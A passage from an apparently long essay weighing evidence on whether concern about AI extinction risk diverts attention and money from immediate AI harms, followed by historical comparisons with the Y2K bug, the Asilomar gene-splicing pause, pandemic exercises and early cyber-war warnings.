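| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

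Only four of the 14 effects were clearly different from zero. Interest in extinction seems to have reduced searches for copyright and AI ethics, and increased searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

Growth in searches for copyright doesn't rule out distraction. They rose a great deal, but Grunewald estimated that they would have risen more if people had been less interested in extinction. The distraction argument needs this comparison, but the estimate assumes that nothing outside the model affected both kinds of search. If artists happened to sue an AI company in a month when extinction was out of the news, the model would wrongly attribute the rise in copyright searches to the lack of interest in extinction. Many people also search for copyright for reasons unrelated to AI. Grunewald accepted that the model was inaccurate and called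 the results weak evidence.

Searches fell for two subjects and rose for two critics of the industry. Someone who looked up Bender in May 2023 may have wanted to follow the argument about extinction rather than learn about biased software. The same doubt applies to the Twitter follower counts. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, all prominent critics, gained followers abruptly around the time of the alarm. This suggests that the alarm gave them a bigger audience, but it doesn't show that the audience paid attention to wrongful arrests.

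The comparison with environmentalism was also inconclusive. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and Grunewald wondered whether concern about climate change had distracted people from it. Over the previous decade, exposure to dirty outdoor air had fallen in richer countries but stayed terrible in poorer ones. Grunewald conceded that exposure could have fallen in richer countries even if concern about climate change had distracted people there.

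Grunewald concluded that the evidence gave some reason to think that attention to extinction risk had not so far reduced attention or money for immediate harms. The evidence covers only the months after the first big alarm, and the alarm of September 2026 was much bigger.

### News coverage

In January 2025, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos published a far larger count of news stories, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the 16,312 that mentioned a negative effect of AI and to sort those effects into categories. One article could fall into several categories.

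| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles mentioned an existential risk. Even if each had replaced an article about another AI harm, coverage of those other harms would have been only about 8% higher without them. Coverage of extinction clearly hadn't displaced coverage of jobs or discrimination by October 2024.

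The figures have some weaknesses. A front-page story counts the same as a paragraph on a website, and an average over almost three years hides any change in coverage during the weeks when extinction was the main AI story. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because many were behind paywalls. In a test on 1,060 summaries, the language model put about 15% in plainly wrong categories.

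About 62% of the 42,853 articles didn't mention any harm. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues' review of 30 studies, which found that coverage of AI had grown strongly and was largely positive, with an emphasis on economics. So before 2026, a reporter who wanted more space for wrongful arrests was competing mainly with stories about what AI could do for business.

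The choice of categories can greatly change how much coverage a topic appears to get. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, used a different list to sort articles from six countries. One category, covering AI safety, failures and limitations, appeared in 20.0% of American articles and 21.4% of Israeli ones. This category includes ordinary unreliability as well as extinction, so the figures don't show nearly three times as much coverage of extinction, and both critics of AI doom and believers in it could cite the 20% as coverage of their own concern. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about chatbots whose safeguards break easily, while right-leaning ones wrote about the end of humanity.

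Both counts stop almost two years before September 2026, and most of what is known about the later surge is anecdotal. The post in which Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic got more than 100 million views in a day, according to *Cât de real este riscul ca inteligența artificială să distrugă omenirea?*, a Romanian news report by Mediafax. The Russian newspaper Kommersant collected reactions from the world's press, including one from a Der Spiegel commentator who would probably have dismissed such warnings as publicity six months earlier. These reports show that attention to extinction rose enormously, but not which stories lost space to it.

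Some critics argued that doomsday stories drew attention away from AI's other harms. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of spending weeks on exaggerated doomsday stories when the rushed adoption of AI has many other potentially fatal outcomes. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI used in war. Neither critic counted stories to support the complaint. Both articles also show that alarm can prompt coverage of immediate harms. Lennard wrote about data centres because so many others were writing about extinction.

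The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, tracks news reports of AI harms in its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. After the surge, the monitor still listed many immediate harms. Of the 17 entries for 1 December 2026, 11 concerned incidents rather than possible future harm, including a lawsuit over sexual images of children, a police officer's misuse of a number-plate reader and attacks on Canadian government networks. None of the 17 was about extinction. The closest was a warning that superintelligence could make the price of houses and gold collapse.

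This is good evidence that journalists were still reporting immediate harms, but poor evidence of how much space they gave them. The monitor groups articles by event, so a warning on a thousand front pages counts once, the same as a local story about one officer. A monthly count of articles would be more useful. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks 14 themes by their share of coverage and finds that some rose, some fell and some came and went. However, a theme's share can fall even when the number of stories about it does not.

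### Research communities

Most researchers who worry about AI work in one of two fields. AI safety covers how to keep very capable systems under control, and includes the risk of human extinction. AI ethics covers fairness, accountability and the harm that AI systems cause now.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 into 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on both. They then examined co-authorship among researchers with at least two papers. In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors belonged to the same field. Fewer than 17% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels had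 been assigned at random.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the connection between the fields as fragile, because 58% of the shortest routes from one to the other pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the authors' field labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, as happens in any science.

This separation doesn't show that safety research has displaced ethics research. Displacement would mean that there were fewer ethics papers than there would have been without safety research. The 83.1% figure doesn't measure that, because it could stay the same whether the number of ethics papers doubled or halved. The totals are slightly more informative. Over six years the two fields produced almost equal numbers of papers at these conferences, so safety research had not replaced ethics research. But the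 totals don't rule out some displacement, because they could be almost equal if one field was catching up as the other slowed down.

Separation could even protect ethics research, because if few people move between the fields, a new safety laboratory will mostly hire people who were never going to study biased hiring. The fields compete more directly for newcomers, such as students choosing a subject for a doctorate, and for money from funders that support both. Co-authorship records do not measure any of these effects.

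"Safety" in these studies also covers more than the risk of extinction. Much of the research concerns faults in systems that people already use, such as image recognition that fails on unfamiliar pictures, so a growing number of safety papers would be weak evidence of growing attention to superintelligence.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model rate how seriously each of 1,775 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never referred to safety research, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics research. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's position outright, 26 of them ethics papers.

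The quarrel that fills opinion columns is therefore very rare in research papers. This is slight evidence against the distraction argument, since ethics researchers apparently devote little of their published work to arguing about extinction. But "disengagement" is a harsh word for most of what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found, since a paper on errors in facial recognition has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. The ratings are also uncertain, because when the two researchers checked 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was mediocre until they read its reasons and changed some of their own scores.

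They also found much common ground between safety and ethics research. Researchers in both fields study how to explain a system's decisions, how to test systems properly and whose values a system should follow. A grant for better testing, even one labelled "safety", could therefore serve both fields. However, papers that engaged seriously with both fields often mentioned discrimination as a danger but tended to do less work than other papers on methods for reducing it.

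### Laws and public bodies

Governments have recently made rules about both kinds of danger. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, makes developers of the most powerful models publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents.

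Lawmakers continued to address immediate harms in the same period. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring.

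California's laws suggest that attention to catastrophic AI risk and attention to immediate harms have both grown. In 2024 the state enacted laws on deepfakes, but Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk. A year later the state had a catastrophic-risk law and was still passing laws on immediate harms. Critics can reply that the number of laws is a poor measure of the effort behind them. A regulator might spend ten times as much on enforcing one law as on another, and most of these laws are too new for anyone to know how spending on them will compare.

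The catastrophic-risk laws leave out ordinary harms. TIME points out that SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require developers to report only the most serious incidents. If police wrongly arrest a man because of a faulty face match, he suffers a real harm, but it falls far below SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. If lawmakers had been ready to make companies report ordinary harms and settled for catastrophes instead, worry about catastrophes would have displaced action on ordinary harms. But they may equally have had the votes only for a narrow law.

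The biggest loss of policy on immediate harms came in January 2025, when President Trump, whose administration wanted less regulation, rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Fear of extinction had little to do with it. The order had also required companies to tell the government about safety tests of their most powerful models, so rescinding it removed protections against both immediate harms and more extreme risks.

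Britain offers the clearest evidence that concern about rarer, larger dangers displaces work on immediate harms. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious security risks, such as AI helping people develop chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. As critics had feared, a public body with expert staff had dropped bias, an immediate harm, from its focus.

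But the new remit also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which criminals already use AI to commit. The government justified the change on grounds of national security, not the danger of superintelligence. The new remit therefore replaced bias with a mixture of current and feared harms. In 2023 the organisers of Britain's summit had argued that existing national and international bodies were best placed to deal with bias, misinformation and lost jobs. That division of labour is sensible if those bodies have the staff and money for the work, but otherwise it neglects those problems.

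### Grants and budgets

Funding is the best test of the distraction argument, because money a foundation spends on one project is not available for another. It is also the area with the least evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding may be one of the main causes of hostility between safety and ethics researchers, but they leave the question to others.

Grunewald looked up grants from two big American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, to three organisations that work on immediate harms. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, a few months after the alarm about extinction, it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, $1 million in 2021 and $1.1 million in August 2023. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies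 said they intended to give more than $200 million to work on immediate harms, but they didn't commit to a timetable.

These grants suggest that attention to both immediate harms and extinction grew, and they rule out a sudden abandonment of immediate harms by funders once extinction was in the news. A slower change is still possible, because foundations can take many months to approve a grant and some of the 2023 money may reflect decisions made before the alarm. The three organisations are also well known, and a small group that lost its funding would be much harder to find.

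Companies have since planned much larger spending on safety. Mediafax reports that in autumn 2026 Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture planned to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation of AI systems. That is at least $200 million a year, about as much as the ten philanthropies promised in total. This money should not be counted as taken from work on immediate harms, because a company that needs outside checks on its own models was very unlikely to give the same sum to civil-rights campaigners.

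The two subjects may still compete for skilled people. Somebody who can test an AI system for dangerous abilities could probably also test one for discrimination, and a large evaluation programme may be able to pay far more than a charity. Charities could therefore struggle to hire even if the total budget for both subjects grew. To find out whether this is happening, someone would have to track where testers go when they change jobs and how long charities take to fill vacancies.

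### Why timing doesn't prove cause

Britain dropped bias from its institute's remit after two years of warnings about extinction. Ford roughly quadrupled its yearly support for the Algorithmic Justice League during those two years. Taken alone, the British decision would suggest that the warnings hurt work on immediate harms, and Ford's that they helped. But in the same period chatbots spread to hundreds of millions of people, and there were several elections and a string of lawsuits. Any of these could have changed what ministers and foundations wanted to fund.

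The surge of September 2026 offers a better chance to separate the causes because it was so sudden. Researchers could count stories about wrongful arrests or biased hiring in the two months before and after Coxon's resignation, and compare newspapers that often put extinction on the front page with those that rarely did. If stories about arrests and hiring fell sharply in the first group but held steady in the second, that would be much stronger evidence of displacement than anything collected so far. However, editors who favor extinction stories may never have had much interest in biased hiring, and the comparison would need to account for that.

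Lists of successful grants cannot show whether AI safety takes funding away from work on immediate harms. Foundations know which applications they turned down, and sometimes why. A foundation that supports both fields could publish how many good proposals on immediate harms it rejected each year, and whether it spent the money on AI safety instead.

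## Preparation for the year-2000 bug, gene splicing and pandemics

Past dangers can help show whether attention and money did any good, because people can compare what they feared with what happened. Even a complete record of where the attention and money went wouldn't show that. The year-2000 computer bug, the first gene-splicing experiments and the prospect of a pandemic all worried well-informed people, and in each case some people prepared.

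The preparation is hard to judge because nothing happens either when it works or when the alarm was false. The economist W. Brian Arthur made fun of this in *The last word on Y2K* (2000), with a story about a German town that heard a rumour that the year 1000 would bring rats. The town hired rat preventers at great expense, no rats appeared, and its leaders complained that they had paid for nothing. People now call this the prevention paradox, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined the phrase for a measure that helps a whole population a lot but each person in it very little. The town's leaders could have learned more by asking whether rats had appeared in a nearby town that hired no preventers.

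### The two-digit year

In the 1960s computer storage was expensive, so programmers commonly stored a year as two digits, leaving out the "19". In 1992 Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old American, was invited to join a class for four-year-olds because she was born in "88", and 92 − 88 = 4. The story comes from *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a software engineer who ran the consulting firm Deloitte's international year-2000 business.

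Software that stored years as two digits could make errors in any calculation that crossed the turn of the century. A child born in 1995 is five in 2000, but 00 − 95 = −95. Payroll software at Berlin's German Opera treated such a child as a 95-year-old and denied the parents a family subsidy. Date comparisons also went wrong, so a credit card issued in 97 and valid until 00 seemed to have expired 97 years before the bank issued it.

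*Distributing liability* (Mulvin, 2020) traces the first warning about the year-2000 bug to the programmer Bob Bemer in 1971. Few people acted on it for 25 years. Bank of America offered a plaque in the 1980s to the first employee who found a year-2000 fault, but didn't start repairing its own code until 1996. Alarm then grew quickly. Retro Report's *From Y2K to 2038* includes news footage from 1998 in which the economist Ed Yardeni puts the risk of a global recession at 40%, and a reporter says that power failures could hit up to 40% of the United States.

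Programmers had two main ways to repair the fault. They could store all four digits of the year, which was a permanent solution but meant changing every program and file that shared the data. Or they could keep two digits and add a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper, but a program with that rule would read 2020 as 1920.

Engineers could find out what needed repairing by setting a system's clock forward. Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, and the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, and the computers shut down the reactor. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. These tests are the best evidence that the danger was real, because they showed what particular machines would have done if nobody had repaired them.

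The tests also showed that most machines would be fine. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that only about 10% used dates. Of those, 4%, or about three controllers, went wrong in 2000. Many of the worst predictions depended on chips built into lifts, power stations and other equipment. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that experts in early 1999 expected 2% to 3% of those chips to fail, but tests late that year pointed to 0.001%.

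### What the repairs cost and what still failed

Nobody knows what the whole effort cost. The US Commerce Department estimated about $100 billion for the United States, including more than $8 billion of federal money. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) put private spending worldwide at $200 billion, while a Newsweek journalist estimated a global total of $500 billion.

Hundreds of faults still got through. A New York video shop billed a customer $91,250 for keeping a film for 100 years, and about 800 slot machines shut down at a Delaware racetrack. Some repairs also caused failures. A botched correction left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

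The most serious known harm from the year-2000 bug happened in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. Age affects the chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome, so the hospital wrongly told about 150 women that they were at low risk. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, four of them gave birth to babies with the condition and two others had late abortions. Staff had noticed odd results but assumed that the mix of women being tested had changed.

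The error lasted from 4 January to 24 May 2000. Both the Cooperation Center and the Senate committee published their final reviews in February, when the hospital was still giving out wrong results. They were broadly right that the failures were minor, but they reached that conclusion too early to catch errors that didn't make a machine stop. Organisations also had little reason to report their own mistakes. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to the official website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Its chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said many people abroad had simply been embarrassed, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

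### The countries that spent little

The main reason to think much of the money was wasted is that places that did little also suffered little. Quiggin (2005) makes this case most fully in *The Y2K scare*. Italy's official year-2000 body first met in February 1999, and the country limited its repairs to critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the New Year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Italy had only small faults at the date change, including errors in a few courthouse computers. Unprepared small businesses and schools in the English-speaking countries also had few problems.

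Quiggin, an Australian economist, concludes that most organisations should have repaired in advance only what they couldn't do without, and fixed everything else when it broke. Quiggin said the same in newspapers in 1999, so the argument isn't just hindsight, but Quiggin also has a stake in being right.

Defenders of the spending reply that the late starters benefited from everyone else's work. Repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, but the price later fell to a few pennies as automatic tools improved. By then the early starters had also learned which equipment didn't need checking. The Senate committee adds that countries did more repairs in the last two months than outsiders realised, that multinational companies fixed their foreign plants, and that many operators had extra staff ready to run things by hand.

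The Cooperation Center also argued that the gap in spending was smaller than it looked. It calculated that in 1999 the United States spent about $195 per telephone line and Italy $97, using lines as a rough guide to how many computers each country had. That comparison covers only 1999, which accounted for just $34 billion of the $134 billion in total American spending estimated by the same research firm. Italy started late and probably spent little before then, so the true gap was likely much wider than two to one.

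Quiggin argues well against the claim that Italy borrowed other countries' work. If the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that somebody had to check one by one, a checklist from America could not have saved Italy. And if borrowing worked so well, Australia could have done it too. His argument is persuasive about Australia, but not every country could wait, because somebody had to pay for the first tools and tests.

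Another of Quiggin's arguments is weaker. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come during 1999. No critical system failed that year, so Quiggin estimates that none would have failed in 2000 even without further repairs. However, organisations repaired their critical systems first, so the lack of failures in 1999 is weak evidence of how unrepaired systems would have performed. Better evidence is that some poorly prepared organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999 without serious trouble.

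The evidence supports repairing critical systems but gives much less support to the rest of the programme. More than 15% of small French businesses had faults in their finance, personnel or production systems, but the country kept functioning. In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, Quiggin recalls being advised to check the microwave ovens while he was on the board of a public body that mostly wrote reports. Nobody has worked out how much of the $100 billion was spent on critical systems such as missiles and reactors rather than on microwaves, so nobody can say what share was wasted. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but its government's 17-page final report on the programme didn't compare costs with benefits.

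Managers had good reasons to overspend, and the pressure on them led to useless repairs as well as useful ones. Anyone who argued for waiting would take the blame if a system failed, but nobody was likely to sue a company for checking too much. An American supermarket had already sued the maker of its cash registers, which could crash for up to five hours when a customer used a card that expired after 1999. The case was settled for $250,000. By 1997 most audit firms were warning clients that they might not approve the accounts of companies whose essential systems weren't ready.

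### The gene-splicing pause and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

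In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The pause was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows researchers kept to it.

About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most gene-splicing work could restart if the precautions matched the estimated risk, but they postponed a few experiments. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary good practice, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories with filtered air. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would do less harm. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into detailed rules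 for the research it funded, with four levels of physical containment.

Government scientists tested whether the rules were needed by putting DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The altered bacteria hardly ever infected the mice, although the virus itself did so very easily. Other work showed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* colonised the human gut poorly. The Institutes began relaxing the rules within about three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only light precautions or were exempt.

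This kind of research has caused no known outbreak. The containment rules probably did little to prevent one, since later evidence suggests most of the experiments would have been harmless anyway. The precautions delayed research by months and required some expensive laboratories, but nobody seems to have added up the total cost. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it.

Asilomar still looks like a reasonable precaution. In 1974 nobody had the evidence about mice and gut bacteria, and if there was a real chance of a new infectious disease, a pause of several months was a small sacrifice to avoid it. The rules were also easy to undo, though people who worry that precautions become permanent can fairly object that regulators seldom relax rules so readily.

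A more serious criticism is that the scientists chose which risks to consider. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda, and concentrated on laboratory accidents, which biologists knew how to prevent. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private. Susan Wright's history *Molecular Politics* (1994) describes how this narrow definition of the problem shaped later regulation. Asilomar may have succeeded partly because it avoided the hardest questions. Its 150 participants probably couldn't have settled them in four days, and might have agreed on nothing if they had tried.

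The public could handle the technical questions about gene splicing better than many scientists feared. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and appointed a board of residents to study them. The board, which had no experts in the field, recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards.

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The programme included several neglected subjects, such as biological weapons and organisms released on purpose, and newer ones, such as AI and synthetic cells. Participants discussed mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Two months earlier, a group of scientists had warned that nobody should make them. That proposal resembles the 1974 letter because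 it asks people not to do one specific thing yet. The rest of Asilomar would be harder to repeat. Berg wrote in 2008 that most gene-splicing researchers in the 1970s had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now worked for companies with commercial interests to protect.

### Pandemic exercises and Covid-19

From January to August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion with federal agencies, a dozen states, hospitals and companies. They responded to an imaginary flu that started in China, reached the United States through returning travellers, infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000.

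The exercise went badly and revealed several problems. Federal agencies weren't sure which of them was in charge. States didn't know how to ask for supplies, and the country could not quickly make enough masks, ventilators and medicines because much of the manufacturing was abroad. Officials described these problems in a draft report in October 2019. Covid-19 reached the United States about three months later, and the same problems recurred.

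Three months was too short to build mask factories, so it would be unfair to blame the government only for ignoring that one report, but earlier exercises had found similar weaknesses. A 2016 exercise called Cygnus found that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The official inquiry into Covid-19 reported in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because it planned mainly for flu and paid too little attention to stopping a new disease from spreading. Realistic scenarios evidently aren't enough, because somebody has to pay to fix the weaknesses they reveal, and planning around a scenario can make people prepare too narrowly.

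Preparedness scores were also poor predictors, at least at first. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index rated 195 countries on such things as laboratories, emergency plans and hospital capacity. It ranked the United States first and Britain second, but both went on to have more deaths per person than many countries with lower scores. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators published a comparison of 177 countries and territories in *The Lancet*. After adjusting for factors such as age, they found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

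This doesn't show that preparation was useless, because well-prepared countries test more people and count more of their dead, so they can look worse than they are. Ledesma and colleagues (2023, *BMJ Global Health*) tried to correct for this by using estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the usual number) and adjusting for age. They found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths, although the United States remained a clear exception. Some of the researchers had helped to produce the index, so they had a stake in the result, but the correction is sensible. Even so, an index can't predict whether politicians will use the good laboratories it records.

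Preparation helped in some places. South Korea mishandled a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and 38 people died. It then changed its laws so that officials could approve new tests quickly in an emergency and trace people's contacts. In early February 2020 it approved a Covid-19 test within weeks of learning about the virus, while the first American test kits were faulty.

Vaccines are an even better example. Researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and new ways to make vaccines, without knowing which disease would come next. Scientists published the genome of the new virus on 10 January 2020, and the first volunteer in an American trial received a vaccine on 16 March. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year. This modelled estimate could be quite inaccurate,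 but even a quarter of that number would easily justify the earlier research. The earlier research doesn't deserve all the credit, though, because the vaccines also depended on enormous spending after the pandemic began.

### How to tell prevention from a false alarm

If people prepare for a disaster and it does not happen, that is weak evidence of whether they prevented it or the threat was never real. To tell which, they have to look for evidence that would differ between the two cases.

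The most direct way to test a danger is to expose a small part of the system to it without protection. Chrysler found a real fault when it put the clocks forward at one plant, and government scientists found that a fear was exaggerated when they fed altered bacteria to mice. Neither had to wait for a disaster to find out. Such tests have limits. For example, testing a single plant can't show whether thousands of failures would set each other off, which was the greatest fear about the year 2000.

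Another method is to find people who didn't prepare, but who faced the same danger and weren't protected by other people's preparations. Italy's experience is good evidence about ordinary Italian computers, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if every country had prepared as little as Italy. The Sheffield hospital case suggests that repairs were useful, since an unrepaired program there did harm in real use, but other unrepaired programs might not have been as harmful.

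Sometimes timing alone shows that a precaution didn't prevent a disaster. In early 1976 a new swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Fearing a pandemic like that of 1918, the American government started vaccinating the public in October and reached more than 40 million people. But the virus had stopped spreading months before the first injection, so the vaccine can't have stopped it. Officials ended the programme in December after reports that the vaccine was causing a rare paralysing illness. The alarm was false and the precaution did harm, but whether the programme was a mistake depends on the odds of a pandemic in early 1976 and on whether the government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited.

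It also helps to write down predictions before the date, including predictions about those who aren't preparing. The people who told travellers to avoid Italy were wrong about something they could easily have checked, and Quiggin was right. By contrast, John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, testified in early 2000 that everybody working on the problem believed they had avoided a major risk of systemic failure, according to Newsday. They knew the systems best, but they had also spent years on the repairs and would probably have said the same if the risk had been small. Mulvin is right that nobody can know exactly what would have happened without the repairs, but there is still plenty to find out about individual systems.

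### What made people act

The three cases differed in ways that help to explain why preparation was so much more thorough in some than in others.

| | How specific the danger was | Who had to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 bug | A known fault, though nobody knew which machines had it | Owners of computers | 1 January 2000 |
| Gene splicing | Named types of experiment, with unknown effects | A fairly small group of researchers and their funders | None, but researchers wanted to restart |
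| Pandemics | A familiar kind of disaster, but an unknown disease | Governments, hospitals, manufacturers and the public | None |

Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, found it striking that corporations and governments championed precaution against the year-2000 bug when they routinely opposed it on global warming. One of their explanations, which Slate describes, is that the bug was a single event. Organisations had to fix their computers by a certain date, after which the problem would be over. A pandemic has no such date, so a government can always put off preparations such as a mask factory for another year.

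Computer owners also kept much of the benefit of their own repairs. A bank that fixed its payroll software could pay its staff, whatever other banks did. By contrast, a health minister who stockpiles masks has to take the money from something voters can see, and a successor may get the credit or throw the masks away when they expire.

A deadline and clear responsibility make people act, but not necessarily wisely. People preparing for the year-2000 bug had both and still wasted money on microwave ovens. Gene splicing had no deadline, but regulators kept reviewing the precautions and dropped the unnecessary ones. Doing the same when tests of embedded chips came back much better than expected in 1999 would have saved a lot of money.

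Preparing for cyber war resembles the year-2000 repairs in some ways. A weak password on a water pump is a specific fault that the water company can fix, and a hired tester can show whether an intruder could get in. But no deadline forces the company to fix it, and an enemy can look for whatever the company missed. Superintelligence is closer to gene splicing in 1974, since a fairly small number of laboratories could agree to pause and nobody knows how bad the result would be. But the laboratories working on AI belong to competing companies, and a safe test like the mouse experiments is much harder to find, because a test on today's machines may not show what a far more capable one would do.

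## Warnings of cyber war since 1991 and what followed

People have warned of cyber war since 1991, mostly by describing an attack that could happen. They could check most predictions about the year-2000 bug by the spring of 2000 because they knew when it would strike, but cyber war has no such date, so a year without an attack can't prove the warnings wrong. Many of the warnings also described what an attack would do, however, and states have since attacked each other's computers often enough to compare those descriptions with what happened.

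### What the warnings predicted

In June 1991 Winn Schwartau, an American security consultant, told Congress that government and business computers were so poorly protected that they were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen", a reference to Japan's surprise attack on the United States in 1941. Schwartau identified a real weakness, but his prediction was vague because he named no attacker, target or year. A former spy, quoted in publicity for one of Schwartau's books, claimed that the testimony led the White House to set up a task force on critical infrastructure. President Clinton did set up such a commission, but not until 1996, and the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City was probably a bigger reason for it.

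*Cyberwar Is Coming!* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 1993) made a more definite prediction, about how armies would use information rather than about hackers causing blackouts. The two RAND researchers thought that the side that knew more would have "decisive advantages" in future wars, and that neither the size of an army nor its speed would decide the outcome.

The blackout became the standard scenario later in the decade. According to Government Executive (1997), a Pentagon advisory panel warned that the country might face an electronic Pearl Harbor and recommended spending $3 billion over five years on defences. USIS Washington File's *Excerpts* (1998) records that in December 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism and infrastructure protection at the White House, said an attack launched that day would be "much, much worse than Pearl Harbor". An early sceptical article, Issues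 in Science and Technology's *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, objected that the menacing scenarios had not happened.

Clarke returned to the subject in *Cyber War*, a 2010 book with Robert Knake. In its main scenario, according to Kakutani's *The Attack Coming From Bytes, Not Bombs* (2010), blackouts hit more than 100 American cities, trains derail, aircraft fall from the sky and chemical plants release chlorine. Blitz Quotidiano's *Cyberwar, gli Stati Uniti non sono pronti* adds that all this takes less than 15 minutes. It puts the deaths in the tens of thousands, while Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Richard A. Clarke and Robert K. Knake, Cyber War* (2013) mentions scores of casualties. In *Book Review*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found a lot of good information in the book mixed with fear-mongering, and didn't recommend it to non-technical readers because they couldn't easily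 tell which was which. A Forbes writer quoted in The Week's *Cyber War* compared Clarke to Cassandra to suggest that the threats might never materialize, although Cassandra's prophecies came true.

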